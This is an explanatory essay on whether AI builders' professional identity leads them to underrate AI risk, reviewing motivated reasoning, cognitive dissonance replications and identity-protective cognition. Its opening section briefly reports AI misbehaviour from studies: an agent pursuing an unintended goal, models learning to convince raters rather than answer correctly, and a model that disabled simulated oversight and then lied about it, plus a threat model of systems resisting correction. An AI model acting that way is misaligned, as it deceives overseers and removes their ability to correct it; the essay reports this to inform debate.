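# Professional identity, cognitive dissonance and commitment to building AI

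## What does it mean to say that AI builders resist seeing the danger in their work?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree sharply about whether their field endangers humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has described changing his mind on the question, argue that intelligent machines could threaten human civilisation. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Most of the dispute is about the technology, but some of it is about whether people who have spent their careers on AI find it harder than others to accept that the work is dangerous, and what psychological process would explain this. Physicists, chemists and biologists have faced the same question about their own fields.

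AI builders are people whose work advances the capabilities of AI systems. Many work in universities, and many at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. To make a system like a chatbot, they take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until it predicts text well. Then they train it further by rewarding outputs that score highly with human raters or automatic checks. Because nobody writes the finished system's behaviour line by line, developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers.

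One way this can go wrong is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. In an experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly.

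A missed coin does no harm, but the worry is about far more capable systems. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A capable system with an unintended goal would therefore tend to gather resources, keep itself running and resist correction, and people might never regain control of it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control need not kill everyone. Its outcomes would vary in severity, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, though they would last indefinitely.

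The evidence for this danger is real but patchy. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. It means that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, above all the artificial settings of the experiments. The studies also covered no system newer than mid-2025, and builders now train much more capable ones. In a typical finding, researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled the simulated oversight in its test environment and then made false statements about having done so. It is still unclear whether such results show goal-directed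 deception or only patterns from the training data that an odd prompt brought out. An informed person can therefore honestly doubt that the danger is large.

### A claim about causes

The charge that AI builders are "in denial" is too vague to test, and it is plainly false of many of them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement shows that a person can build AI while acknowledging the danger, though its signatories chose to sign, so they may not be representative of their colleagues.

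A testable version of the charge is that a career spent on AI makes a person give less weight to evidence of danger than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe how the same person would have judged the evidence after a career in, for example, weather forecasting, so every test has to find a substitute for that comparison. A builder could take the danger very seriously and still take it less seriously than they would have as a forecaster. The charge could be true however large or small the danger is, and if AI turned out to be safe, builders who had discounted the warnings because of their careers would have been right by luck.

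People who say that AI builders resist seeing the danger in their work usually have motivated reasoning in mind, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separated the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular answer. Someone who wants a particular answer searches memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, a student who wants to believe in her academic future may recall her successes more readily than her failures. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that looks reasonable, and strong contrary arguments often force them to give it up. The effect seems to be most common where information is ambiguous, according to the review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher,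 Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), and the evidence on AI risk is certainly ambiguous.

Everyone wants the danger from AI to be small, but builders also have their professional identity at stake, meaning the part of their sense of who they are and of their worth that rests on their occupation. *Provisional Selves* (Ibarra, 1999), drawing on earlier work, defines professional identity as the fairly stable set of attributes, beliefs, values, motives and experiences through which people define themselves in a professional role, and adds that it is easier to change early in a career. For someone who has spent fifteen years on language models, accepting that the work may end in catastrophe also means questioning what those years were for.

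Hutmacher and colleagues think that how strongly people reason towards a conclusion they want probably depends mainly on how relevant the issue is to their identity, though they call for more research on whether identity is always involved. They use the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. The news threatens a daily pleasure, but it also bears on a small part of the person's identity, much smaller than a career, and that may be why they look for flaws in the study.

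### Four builders

Several different states of mind can pass for resistance. Imagine four builders who all go to work on Monday to make models more capable.

Maren doubts the danger on the merits. She first thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, with odds of about 1 to 200. She then read a careful study of deception by AI models and judged its results four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence, she multiplied her old odds by four to get 4 to 200, or a probability of about 2%. She has given the study its full weight and is still not very worried.

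Tomas's disbelief is partly motivated. He began at odds of 1 to 100, twice Maren's. If the study had been about a field he cared nothing about, he would have raised his odds by the same factor of four for a result like this, to about 4%. But he has spent his career on these models, so he looks for flaws and finds a few, as he could in any study. He then only doubles his odds, to 2 to 100, or about 2%.

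So Maren and Tomas state the same number and may well give the same reasons for it. Wanting a conclusion and already believing it can lead to identical judgements, which psychologists call the problem of observational equivalence. Extra scrutiny of an unwelcome result does not prove a motive either. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two views of such scrutiny. On the first, a person whose beliefs rest on good grounds is right to look harder at evidence against them. On the second, the quality of a study does not depend on whether anyone likes its result.

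Public argument about AI risk contains plenty of material for a doubter like Maren. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into their premises. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that opponents differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about what causes what, and rarely over present facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can guarantee lasting control of a superintelligent system, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about such things as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A knowledgeable person can honestly be optimistic on these questions. The questions also leave a lot of room for different answers,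 which would suit Tomas, but the paper makes no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people handle knowledge of atrocities. In *States of Denial* (2001), he sorted denials by what the person rejects. In literal denial, the person rejects the fact itself, for example by saying that no model deceived anyone. In interpretive denial, the person grants that something happened but gives it another meaning, for example by saying that the model was pattern matching and "deception" is the wrong word. Cohen added that people can make such statements in good faith and be right. The remark about pattern matching may be an example, since Uuk and colleagues, three of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, list the same possibility among their caveats. A listener therefore can't conclude from that remark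 alone that Tomas is in denial.

Priya thinks there is a one in ten chance that humanity loses control of AI, and will say so if a friend asks. She still works on speeding up training runs, and her belief doesn't affect anything she does or how she sleeps. This resembles what Cohen called implicatory denial, in which someone accepts the facts and their usual meaning but not their psychological, political or moral implications. He had experienced it as a child in apartheid South Africa, where he sensed that something was deeply wrong, but his awareness of it came and went without his choosing.

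Daniel also says one in ten, and it frightens him. He justifies continuing by saying that someone less careful would replace him if he resigned, and that by staying he can press his company to test its models properly. The first reason is the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing to do the work changes nothing because someone else would do it. Cohen's category of implicatory denial covers both Daniel and Priya, since it includes justifications as well as plain indifference, though Cohen allowed that the justifications are sometimes sound. The two cases still differ, because Daniel's justification depends on claims that others can check, such as who would replace him and what his company does when he objects, whereas Priya has made no such claims.

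The causal claim is about people like Tomas, who underrate the danger. A career in AI might also numb people like Priya, or teach people like Daniel to argue well for staying, but neither of them underrates the danger, so those would be separate effects and would need their own evidence. Daniel's conduct doesn't prove that builders cannot see the danger, because he and his critics disagree about what to do.

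### What would count against it

If a survey found that AI builders rate the danger lower than outsiders do, professional identity might not be the cause. Pay and company shares could have the same effect. Unworried people may also be more likely to enter the field and worried ones to leave it. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported one such departure, by an Anthropic researcher. Builders may also know the systems better than their critics, but there is a little evidence against the idea that unconcerned people are better informed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry have more reason to read that research.

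In a common experimental design, researchers describe the same method to everyone but tell some participants that it produced a welcome result and others an unwelcome one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this often fails to isolate the effect of motive, because changing the result changes other things that affect people's reasoning. Prior belief is the clearest example, since a surprising result makes a study look less credible even to a reader who does not care how it came out.

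Hutmacher and colleagues describe a more careful design. Participants first reported their beliefs about a policy, such as whether it worked, and separately whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and some not. Both belief and preference affected their judgements.

Researchers could run a version of this experiment for AI. They would recruit builders and outsiders with similar technical knowledge and similar starting estimates of the danger, and ask them all to rate the methods of one study on deception by AI models. Only half of each group would see the study's alarming results. If the claim is right, seeing the results should lower the builders' ratings more than the outsiders'. An equal drop in both groups would count against the claim. The test could still miss part of the effect, because Tomas's starting estimate may itself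 be a product of his career, and matching him with an outsider who shares it would hide that influence.

Following people over time avoids this problem, but it takes a long time. Professional identity becomes more fixed with experience, so the claim implies that alarming evidence should change the minds of twenty-year veterans less than those of newcomers who had the same information and started with the same opinion. If the veterans changed their views just as much, that would count against the claim. People who leave AI for reasons unrelated to risk, such as illness in the family or a partner's new job, would make another good test, provided that their income did not change much. After leaving, they have less of a professional identity to protect. If they went on weighing new evidence exactly as their former colleagues did, year after year, it would be hard to maintain that their careers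 had been lowering their estimates of the danger.

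## What does cognitive dissonance theory predict, and has it survived replication?

Tomas looks for flaws in a study of deception because the study threatens something he has a stake in. The best-known explanation for this behavior is cognitive dissonance theory, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger set out in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). It holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct, and that they try to reduce this discomfort. FORRT's textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of a man called Paul who speaks out against cruelty to animals while eating a steak.

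Two years after the book, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarized the reasoning in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. If someone privately believes one thing but has said the opposite in public, the two facts clash, because people normally say what they think. The person's reasons for saying it, such as a reward or a threat, fit with the statement. If D is the total weight of everything that clashes with the statement and C is the total weight of everything that fits with it, the amount of dissonance depends on the fraction D/(D + C). Adding to C, for example with a larger reward, therefore reduces dissonance even though it has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

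Suppose Tomas reads a strong argument that his work could end in catastrophe, and he can't find a flaw in it. Suppose also that the clash between the argument and his job has a weight of 6, and that his reasons for doing the job, such as the interest of the problems and the diseases AI might help cure, have a weight of 4. These numbers are arbitrary and only illustrate the theory. The fraction is 6/(6 + 4), or 6/10, and he has four ways to reduce it.

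He can change his belief by deciding that the argument is weak. If that cuts the clash from 6 to 1, the fraction falls to 1/5. He can change his conduct by resigning or moving to AI safety research, so that his current work no longer conflicts with the argument, though his past work still would. He can add a justification, such as that someone less careful would take his place, which might raise his reasons from 4 to 6 and lower the fraction to 6/12. Or he can play down the conflict, perhaps by telling himself that people have worried about every new technology. If this halves the weight of the clash, the fraction falls to 3/7.

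Only changing the belief means underrating the danger. If Tomas added a justification, he would end up like Daniel, who puts the odds of disaster at one in ten and has reasons for staying. If he played down the conflict, he would end up like Priya, who gives the same odds and is untroubled. So the theory does not by itself imply that builders will deny the danger. Festinger expected people to change whatever is easiest to change, and for most builders that is probably the belief. Leaving a job costs income and is public, whereas a private estimate of an uncertain risk can drift from 4% to 2% without even the person who holds it noticing. For a builder who has signed a public warning, the belief may be harder to give up.

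Later psychologists added more ways to reduce dissonance. People can deny responsibility, which overlaps with moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harmful conduct. They can also blame their discomfort on something else, such as a stuffy room. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, warn that having so many outlets could make the theory impossible to refute. If Tomas denies the danger, a believer in the theory can attribute this to dissonance, and if Priya is untroubled, the believer can say she has already got rid of hers. The theory is testable only where researchers state beforehand what they expect people to do.

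### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith predicted that the more someone is paid for saying what he does not believe, the less he will come to believe it. They recruited 71 male psychology students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely told some students that the assistant who usually spoke to the next participant had not turned up, and asked them to step in and tell her that the tasks were fun. He offered some of them one dollar for this and others twenty, which was a lot of money for a few minutes' work in the 1950s. The supposed next participant, a young woman in the waiting room, was working for the researchers. A control group did the tasks but made no claims about them. Finally, an interviewer who did not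 know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Students paid twenty dollars rated them −0.05, which is not reliably different, and those paid one dollar rated them +1.35. If higher pay produced more agreement, the students paid twenty dollars should have given the higher ratings. On Festinger's account, twenty dollars is a good enough reason for a small lie, so little dissonance remains. One dollar is a poor reason, and because the student could not take back what he had said, he eased the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting. By the same logic, a high salary should make someone building AI less inclined to explain the danger away, because the money already gives them a reason to do the job.

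The researchers secretly recorded the conversations to check whether the students paid one dollar had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Raters who did not know the payments scored the conversations on five measures, including how persuasive the student was, and the twenty-dollar group scored slightly higher on all five.

Festinger and Carlsmith criticised an earlier study because more people had complied when the reward was larger, which left groups that were no longer comparable. Their own experiment had a similar weakness. Their analysis left out 11 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some had become suspicious and some had refused the job. Two in the one-dollar group had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had to say it was fun, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain. Several of these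 students were unwilling to go along with the lie, and leaving them out may have raised the one-dollar group's average rating. With only 20 students in each final group, a few people could make a difference.

### A good and competent person

Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, changed the theory in a way that makes it easier to apply to people building a technology that might kill people. According to McGraw Hill's *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, he thought people want to appear reasonable to themselves. On his account, discomfort comes from a clash between what people did and their picture of themselves as good and competent. The students who took one dollar to tell a stranger that a peg task was fun were uncomfortable because they had misled someone for almost nothing, which a decent and sensible person would not do. A student who thought of himself as a liar would have felt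 no such conflict. People with the highest opinion of themselves should therefore feel the most discomfort.

In his self-affirmation theory, Claude Steele argued that people want to feel adequate overall and care less about being consistent on any particular point. Someone who has acted against his beliefs should therefore be able to restore his self-regard in a different area, for example by thinking about a value he holds dear, without changing his mind. Steele and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people given such an opportunity changed their attitudes less.

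These versions fit a career better than Festinger's does. He wrote about a clash between particular beliefs and acts, which good reasons can outweigh. A builder who has published for fifteen years, trained students and won prizes has more at stake than a single inconsistency. If AI is dangerous, the work that made him feel competent may also have made him harmful. His salary explains why he took the job, but it doesn't show that he is a good man. This kind of threat should mainly trouble people whose sense of worth rests on their occupation.

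Both revisions make testable predictions. If Aronson is right, conscientious builders who take pride in doing good should find it harder than cynical ones to accept the argument that their work is dangerous, which would be a problem for companies that recruit idealists. If Steele is right, a builder whose sense of worth also rests on her family or her church should be able to look at the evidence more calmly than one whose sense of worth rests on her work alone. She might still not act on it, because affirmation would remove her need to deny the danger but might also remove the discomfort that could have made her leave.

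### Thirty-nine laboratories

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from induced compliance experiments, in which researchers get people to act against an opinion and then measure the opinion again. From the 1960s on, researchers increasingly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write an essay for a policy they opposed, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply instructing the others to write. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would feel more dissonance and change their minds more, because they could not blame the experimenter. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran one such experiment in 1983 with 30 students, ten in each of three groups. They reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals differ), compared with an average of about 0.4 in social psychology.

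Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment. They fixed the plan in advance, and 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. In nearly every laboratory the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. The experimenter told one group to write arguments for the rise. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter told them it was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form acknowledging this. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into. Most of the students had rated the fee rise on a nine-point scale at least a week earlier, and they rated it again right after writing.

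Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse. On a nine-point scale of perceived freedom, those who argued for the fee rise after a reminder averaged 6.5, against 4.4 for those who were simply instructed to do so. But the reminder did not make them more favourable to the fee rise. After the essay, the reminded students rated it at 2.60 and the instructed students at 2.66, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The study was large enough to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with high probability, so even a moderate effect of choice is very unlikely under these conditions, and one as large as the 1983 effect is less likely still.

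Writing against their own view did shift students' ratings. Students who wrote about other topics rated the fee rise at 2.14, which was 0.26 standard deviations below those who had freely argued for it. Among students with an earlier rating, those who had freely argued for the rise moved by 1.00 point and those who had written on other topics by 0.47, so the essay accounts for about half a point out of nine. On average the students still strongly opposed the rise. The essay writers also reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those with the neutral task, as Festinger would have expected.

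However, the most uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the fee rise than the others. If people change their minds to escape discomfort, one might expect these students to have moved furthest in favour of it. Vaidis and colleagues treat this result with caution because they did not design the study to test it, and because psychologists disagree about how discomfort and attitude change should relate. They also mention a simpler explanation for the half point, that anyone who spends five minutes thinking up reasons for a fee rise may find a few of them convincing. Such self-persuasion needs no discomfort, but it does not explain why the writers felt it.

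Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who work on dissonance, objected that the instructed students had not felt very constrained, since their average of 4.4 is near the middle of the scale. If both groups felt fairly free, the theory predicts that both would change their minds, and both did. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a Psychology Today column carried by the site QOSHE, they added that Croyle and Cooper had found the attitude change in only one of their two experiments, which made the original a strange choice for a replication. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free students said they felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Among those who had argued for the fee rise, only those who reported a high degree of freedom shifted towards it.

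Sleegers and colleagues, who had worked on the replication, were not persuaded. They pointed to nine earlier studies that researchers had counted as support for the theory even though the instructed group had felt freer than theirs did. The pattern in the new analysis is also only a correlation. Students with strong views about fees might both feel less free while writing and be less likely to change their minds, with no dissonance involved. Among students with the neutral task, those who felt freer ended up less favourable to the fee rise, which the theory does not obviously explain. The Harmon-Joneses had also suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if a brief filler task can abolish dissonance, it would hardly ever occur in ordinary life, where people are always in the middle of doing something. This matters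 for people building AI, who have many other tasks to do each day.

The older experiments cannot settle the dispute because nearly all of them were very small. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 essay experiments, in which the median study had 13.5 people per condition and the largest had 70. A researcher needs 86 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size. None of the earlier researchers had registered a plan in advance. The evidence for self-affirmation also comes from small, older experiments. One of Steele and Liu's divided 76 people among six conditions, and another divided 24 among four. In 1997 Hart Blanton and colleagues reported that some affirmations increase the need for self-justification, apparently when they remind people of the standard they have broken. Praising AI builders as responsible people might therefore increase their dissonance, but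 Blanton's study also had only about 15 people per condition. It is plausible that self-affirmation relieves dissonance, but the evidence is weak, and no one has tested it on the scale of the 39-laboratory study.

Another method with a confusingly similar name is the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall, as if people were talking themselves into the choice. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this can happen when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a woman likes one wine at 6 and another at 5, but her ratings vary, and on the first day she gives both 5.5. She picks the one she prefers. On the second day she rates them 6 and 5, so the ratings have moved apart although her taste is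 the same. Partly because of doubts about the method, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes using the replication data to compare cultures instead. Studies of careers face the same problem. A man who turned down climate research for AI and now thinks AI is fairly safe may have talked himself into that view, or he may have chosen AI because he already held it.

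### The flood that never came

The theory owes much of its fame to the story of a doomsday group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when no saucer came, Martin received a "Christmas message" explaining that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and that followers who had avoided publicity began eagerly spreading the word. Readers may be tempted to apply this story to an AI builder who becomes more committed as contrary evidence accumulates.

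*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief follower, had sent announcements to the press, and he lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting the prophecy too aggressively. After the date passed, the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

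The researchers also influenced the group. Martin revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead's reply seems like a textbook example of commitment. He said he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message. Laughead may have meant every word, but he was responding to a researcher's pretense, so his reply is poor evidence of what believers do when left alone.

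Kelly's conclusion does not refute the theory. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and infers from their silence that they dropped the prophecy. All three leaders went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how this wider belief deepened. People may give up a prediction but keep the outlook that produced it. An AI builder, for example, could concede that models sometimes deceive but remain sure that the field as a whole is safe. A comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the mischievous point that Festinger's team illustrated the theory by publicising it after their own case had failed to support it. But if the team misrepresented the case intentionally, as Kelly argues, the theory would not explain their behaviour,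 because it is about how people come to deceive themselves.

In their Psychology Today column, the Harmon-Joneses reply that Festinger never claimed belief would always intensify or that it would last forever. He listed five conditions for belief to intensify. They cite a more controlled test from 1975, in which Christians read an article arguing that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine became firmer in their faith. Of all the experiments, this is the closest to someone who builds AI reading a strong argument against the work. But it is a single old study, and the readers who accepted the article may have differed from the rest in other ways.

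### Five minutes and fifteen years

The large replication gives solid support to two of the theory's predictions: people who act against their opinion feel uncomfortable, and their opinion moves a little towards what they did. The prediction that opinions move further when people choose freely failed its biggest test, but it may still be true because there is a dispute over how free the instructed students felt. Nobody has shown convincingly that the discomfort causes the change in opinion. The claim about builders depends most on this causal link, because it says that people weigh the evidence differently when the truth would hurt.

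The size of the effect is also hard to apply to builders because their situation differs from the students'. The students wrote for five minutes about a policy that somebody else would decide and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment did not measure whether the half-point shift lasted until the next day. A career gives thousands of occasions for a similar shift, and the shifts might add up or fade each time. The students also opposed the fee rise before they argued for it, whereas many builders believed in AI before they met the warnings. Experiments on escalation of commitment, where people put more into a failing course they began themselves, are closer to the builders' situation in this respect.

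Self-persuasion might matter more for builders than dissonance does. When they write grant applications, give recruitment talks and tell journalists what AI will do for medicine, they have to think of reasons why the work is good. If the students changed their views because they found some of their own arguments convincing, builders could come to underrate the danger without feeling any discomfort or threat to their identity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing builders who constantly have to promote the work with equally experienced colleagues who write code and never have to argue for it. If self-persuasion is the cause, the first group should have drifted much further from their original estimates of the danger.

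## Do experts read evidence so as to protect their professional group?

Dissonance and self-persuasion could affect Tomas even if he worked alone, but he also has colleagues whose good opinion he needs. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has a theory that this need affects how people read evidence through identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group that matters to their identity.

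The theory starts from how a mistaken belief affects the person who holds it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, apply it to public disputes over risk. Imagine a shopkeeper in a conservative American town who wrongly concludes that burning fossil fuels is harmless. Her vote and her driving have too little effect on the climate for the mistake to harm her noticeably. If she correctly concludes that burning them is harmful, and her neighbours see that opinion as a mark of the other side, she may lose their trust and some of their custom. She therefore benefits from noticing the evidence that keeps her in good standing with them, and she can do this without being aware of it. Kahan and colleagues decline to call this irrational because it serves each person well, though a country full of people who do it will make bad decisions about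 the climate.

They also think it is rare. On most questions, people of every outlook reach views close to what the best available evidence supports. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics cure infections, for example. People divide when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty to one group against another.

In dissonance theory the threat comes from a person's own beliefs and conduct, whereas here it comes from other people. The difference shows when a builder changes jobs. Suppose he leaves a company where everyone laughs at extinction risk for one where most people worry about it. His fifteen years of work are the same as before, so dissonance gives him as much reason as ever to belittle the danger. Identity-protective cognition implies that his opinion will drift towards that of his new colleagues. It could even lead him to overrate the danger, if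 alarm is what they respect. (He might also drift because they know things he didn't, which would be ordinary learning.)

The argument about personal consequences fits some AI builders better than others. A junior engineer is in much the same position as the shopkeeper, since her estimate of extinction risk has almost no effect on whether humanity survives, but her colleagues may care about it a good deal. A chief scientist who decides whether to release a model has a stronger reason to estimate the risk correctly, because a mistake could harm him and his family.

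### Skin cream and handguns

To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults an online puzzle in 2013. They first measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Some participants then read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw a table like the one below. The numbers here are invented, but they are easy to misread in the same way.

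| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use the cream | 100 | 20 |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. They were more likely to get worse. Of the 280 people who used the cream, 200 (71%) improved, compared with 100 (83%) of the 120 who did not use it. Many people decide that the cream works because 200 is much more than 80 in the top row, and others because 200 is more than 100 in the left column. Neither comparison accounts for the fact that more people used the cream than went without it.

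Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the right answer was that the cream helped. The remaining two versions used the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. Bans went with less crime in one version, as liberals tend to expect, and with more crime in the other, as conservatives tend to expect.

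Of all answers to the puzzle, 59% were wrong. In the skin cream version, politics made no meaningful difference, but numeracy helped a great deal. Three-quarters of the most numerate tenth got that version right, compared with only 57% for the handgun version. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people whose side the correct answer favoured were more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side it went against. The gap was 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

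They explain the wider gap by selective effort. Numerate people accepted the quick, wrong reading as readily as anyone else when it agreed with their politics. When it did not, they kept working until they found the right answer, which less numerate people often could not do. For example, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate liberals to spot that a ban went with falling crime, but only 11 points more likely, well within the margin of error, to spot that a ban went with rising crime.

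This result would be awkward for AI, because builders are much better with numbers than most people. Those best equipped to check a study of deception by AI models would also be best equipped to explain away a result they disliked. But this part of the finding is fragile. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16, and the most numerate tenth included only about 110 people, fewer than thirty for each version of the puzzle.

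Later studies have not supported the claim that numeracy increases polarisation. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment to a plan fixed in advance and could not confirm the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported the result given in their title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. There is therefore no good reason to think that mathematical talent makes AI builders more biased than other people or protects them from bias.

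### Surprise without a motive

The gap between liberals and conservatives may come from their different prior beliefs rather than from motivated reasoning. Tappin and colleagues pointed out that a surprising result makes a study look less credible even to a reader with no stake in it. People who start with different beliefs can therefore judge the same study differently.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all studies of deception by AI models are sound and half are worthless. A sound study gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and a worthless one reports dangerous deception half the time, regardless of the truth. A builder thinks there is a 10% chance that the models are dangerously deceptive, and a critic thinks there is a 90% chance. Both read a study that reports dangerous deception.

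The builder expects 100 sound studies to produce 18 alarms, 9 from the ten cases where the danger is real and 9 false alarms from the other ninety. He expects 100 worthless studies to produce 50. So he puts the chance that this study is sound at 18 in 68, or about 26%. The critic expects 82 alarms from the 100 sound studies, and so puts the chance at 82 in 132, or about 62%. Neither cares how the study came out and neither has made an error, but the critic will think the builder is making excuses.

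This may apply to the handgun puzzle too. Participants only had to say what the table showed, and their opinion of gun bans had no bearing on that, but expectations can affect how carefully people look. An accountant is more likely to add up a column again if the total surprises her. Kahan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a result they had not predicted. People of average political outlook did about 26 points better when the table showed crime rising after a ban, perhaps because many participants of all outlooks already expected bans to fail. A critic can reply that if expectations explain this result, they may also explain the partisan gap.

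*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, a later study of judges by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), gives a reply for Kahan's side. In Bayes' rule, the weight of new evidence is separate from what a person believed beforehand, so someone who marks down a study because it contradicts him counts his old opinion twice. Psychologists call this error confirmation bias. The argument holds when readers can inspect the methods and judge their reliability. Often they can't, and then a surprising result is some evidence about the study's reliability, as it was for the builder and the critic. Even where marking down the study is a mistake, a person with no group to please could make it too, so confirmation bias alone does not show that people are protecting their standing.

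An experiment could separate the desire to protect one's group from the influence of prior beliefs by keeping the evidence and prior beliefs the same and changing only what the answer means for the person's group. Researchers could record AI builders' estimates of the danger, then ask them all to rate the same alarming study. A randomly chosen half would learn that their colleagues will see their ratings under their names, and the rest that nobody will. Prior beliefs would be the same on average in both halves, so a harsher rating from the first half would have to come from concern about standing. Because people sometimes tell colleagues things they don't believe, the researchers would need to ask again in private some weeks later to find out whether the opinion had lasted.

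Researchers could also look for people whose expectations conflict with their group loyalties. For example, an AI builder might privately expect models to deceive their users while his colleagues think the idea is silly. If his expectations shape how he reads evidence, he will be lenient toward a study that finds deception. If he is protecting his place in the group, he will look for flaws in it.

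Another approach is to ask for judgements that expectations should hardly affect. A surprising conclusion may make a study less believable, but it should not make the prose harder to follow. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 7,040 people, who read research summaries that were identical except for their conclusions. One summary might report that liberals were more open-minded than conservatives, and another the reverse. Across the experiments, offended readers were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that data could answer the question. They also endorsed contradictory complaints, such as that the findings were preposterous and that they were old news.

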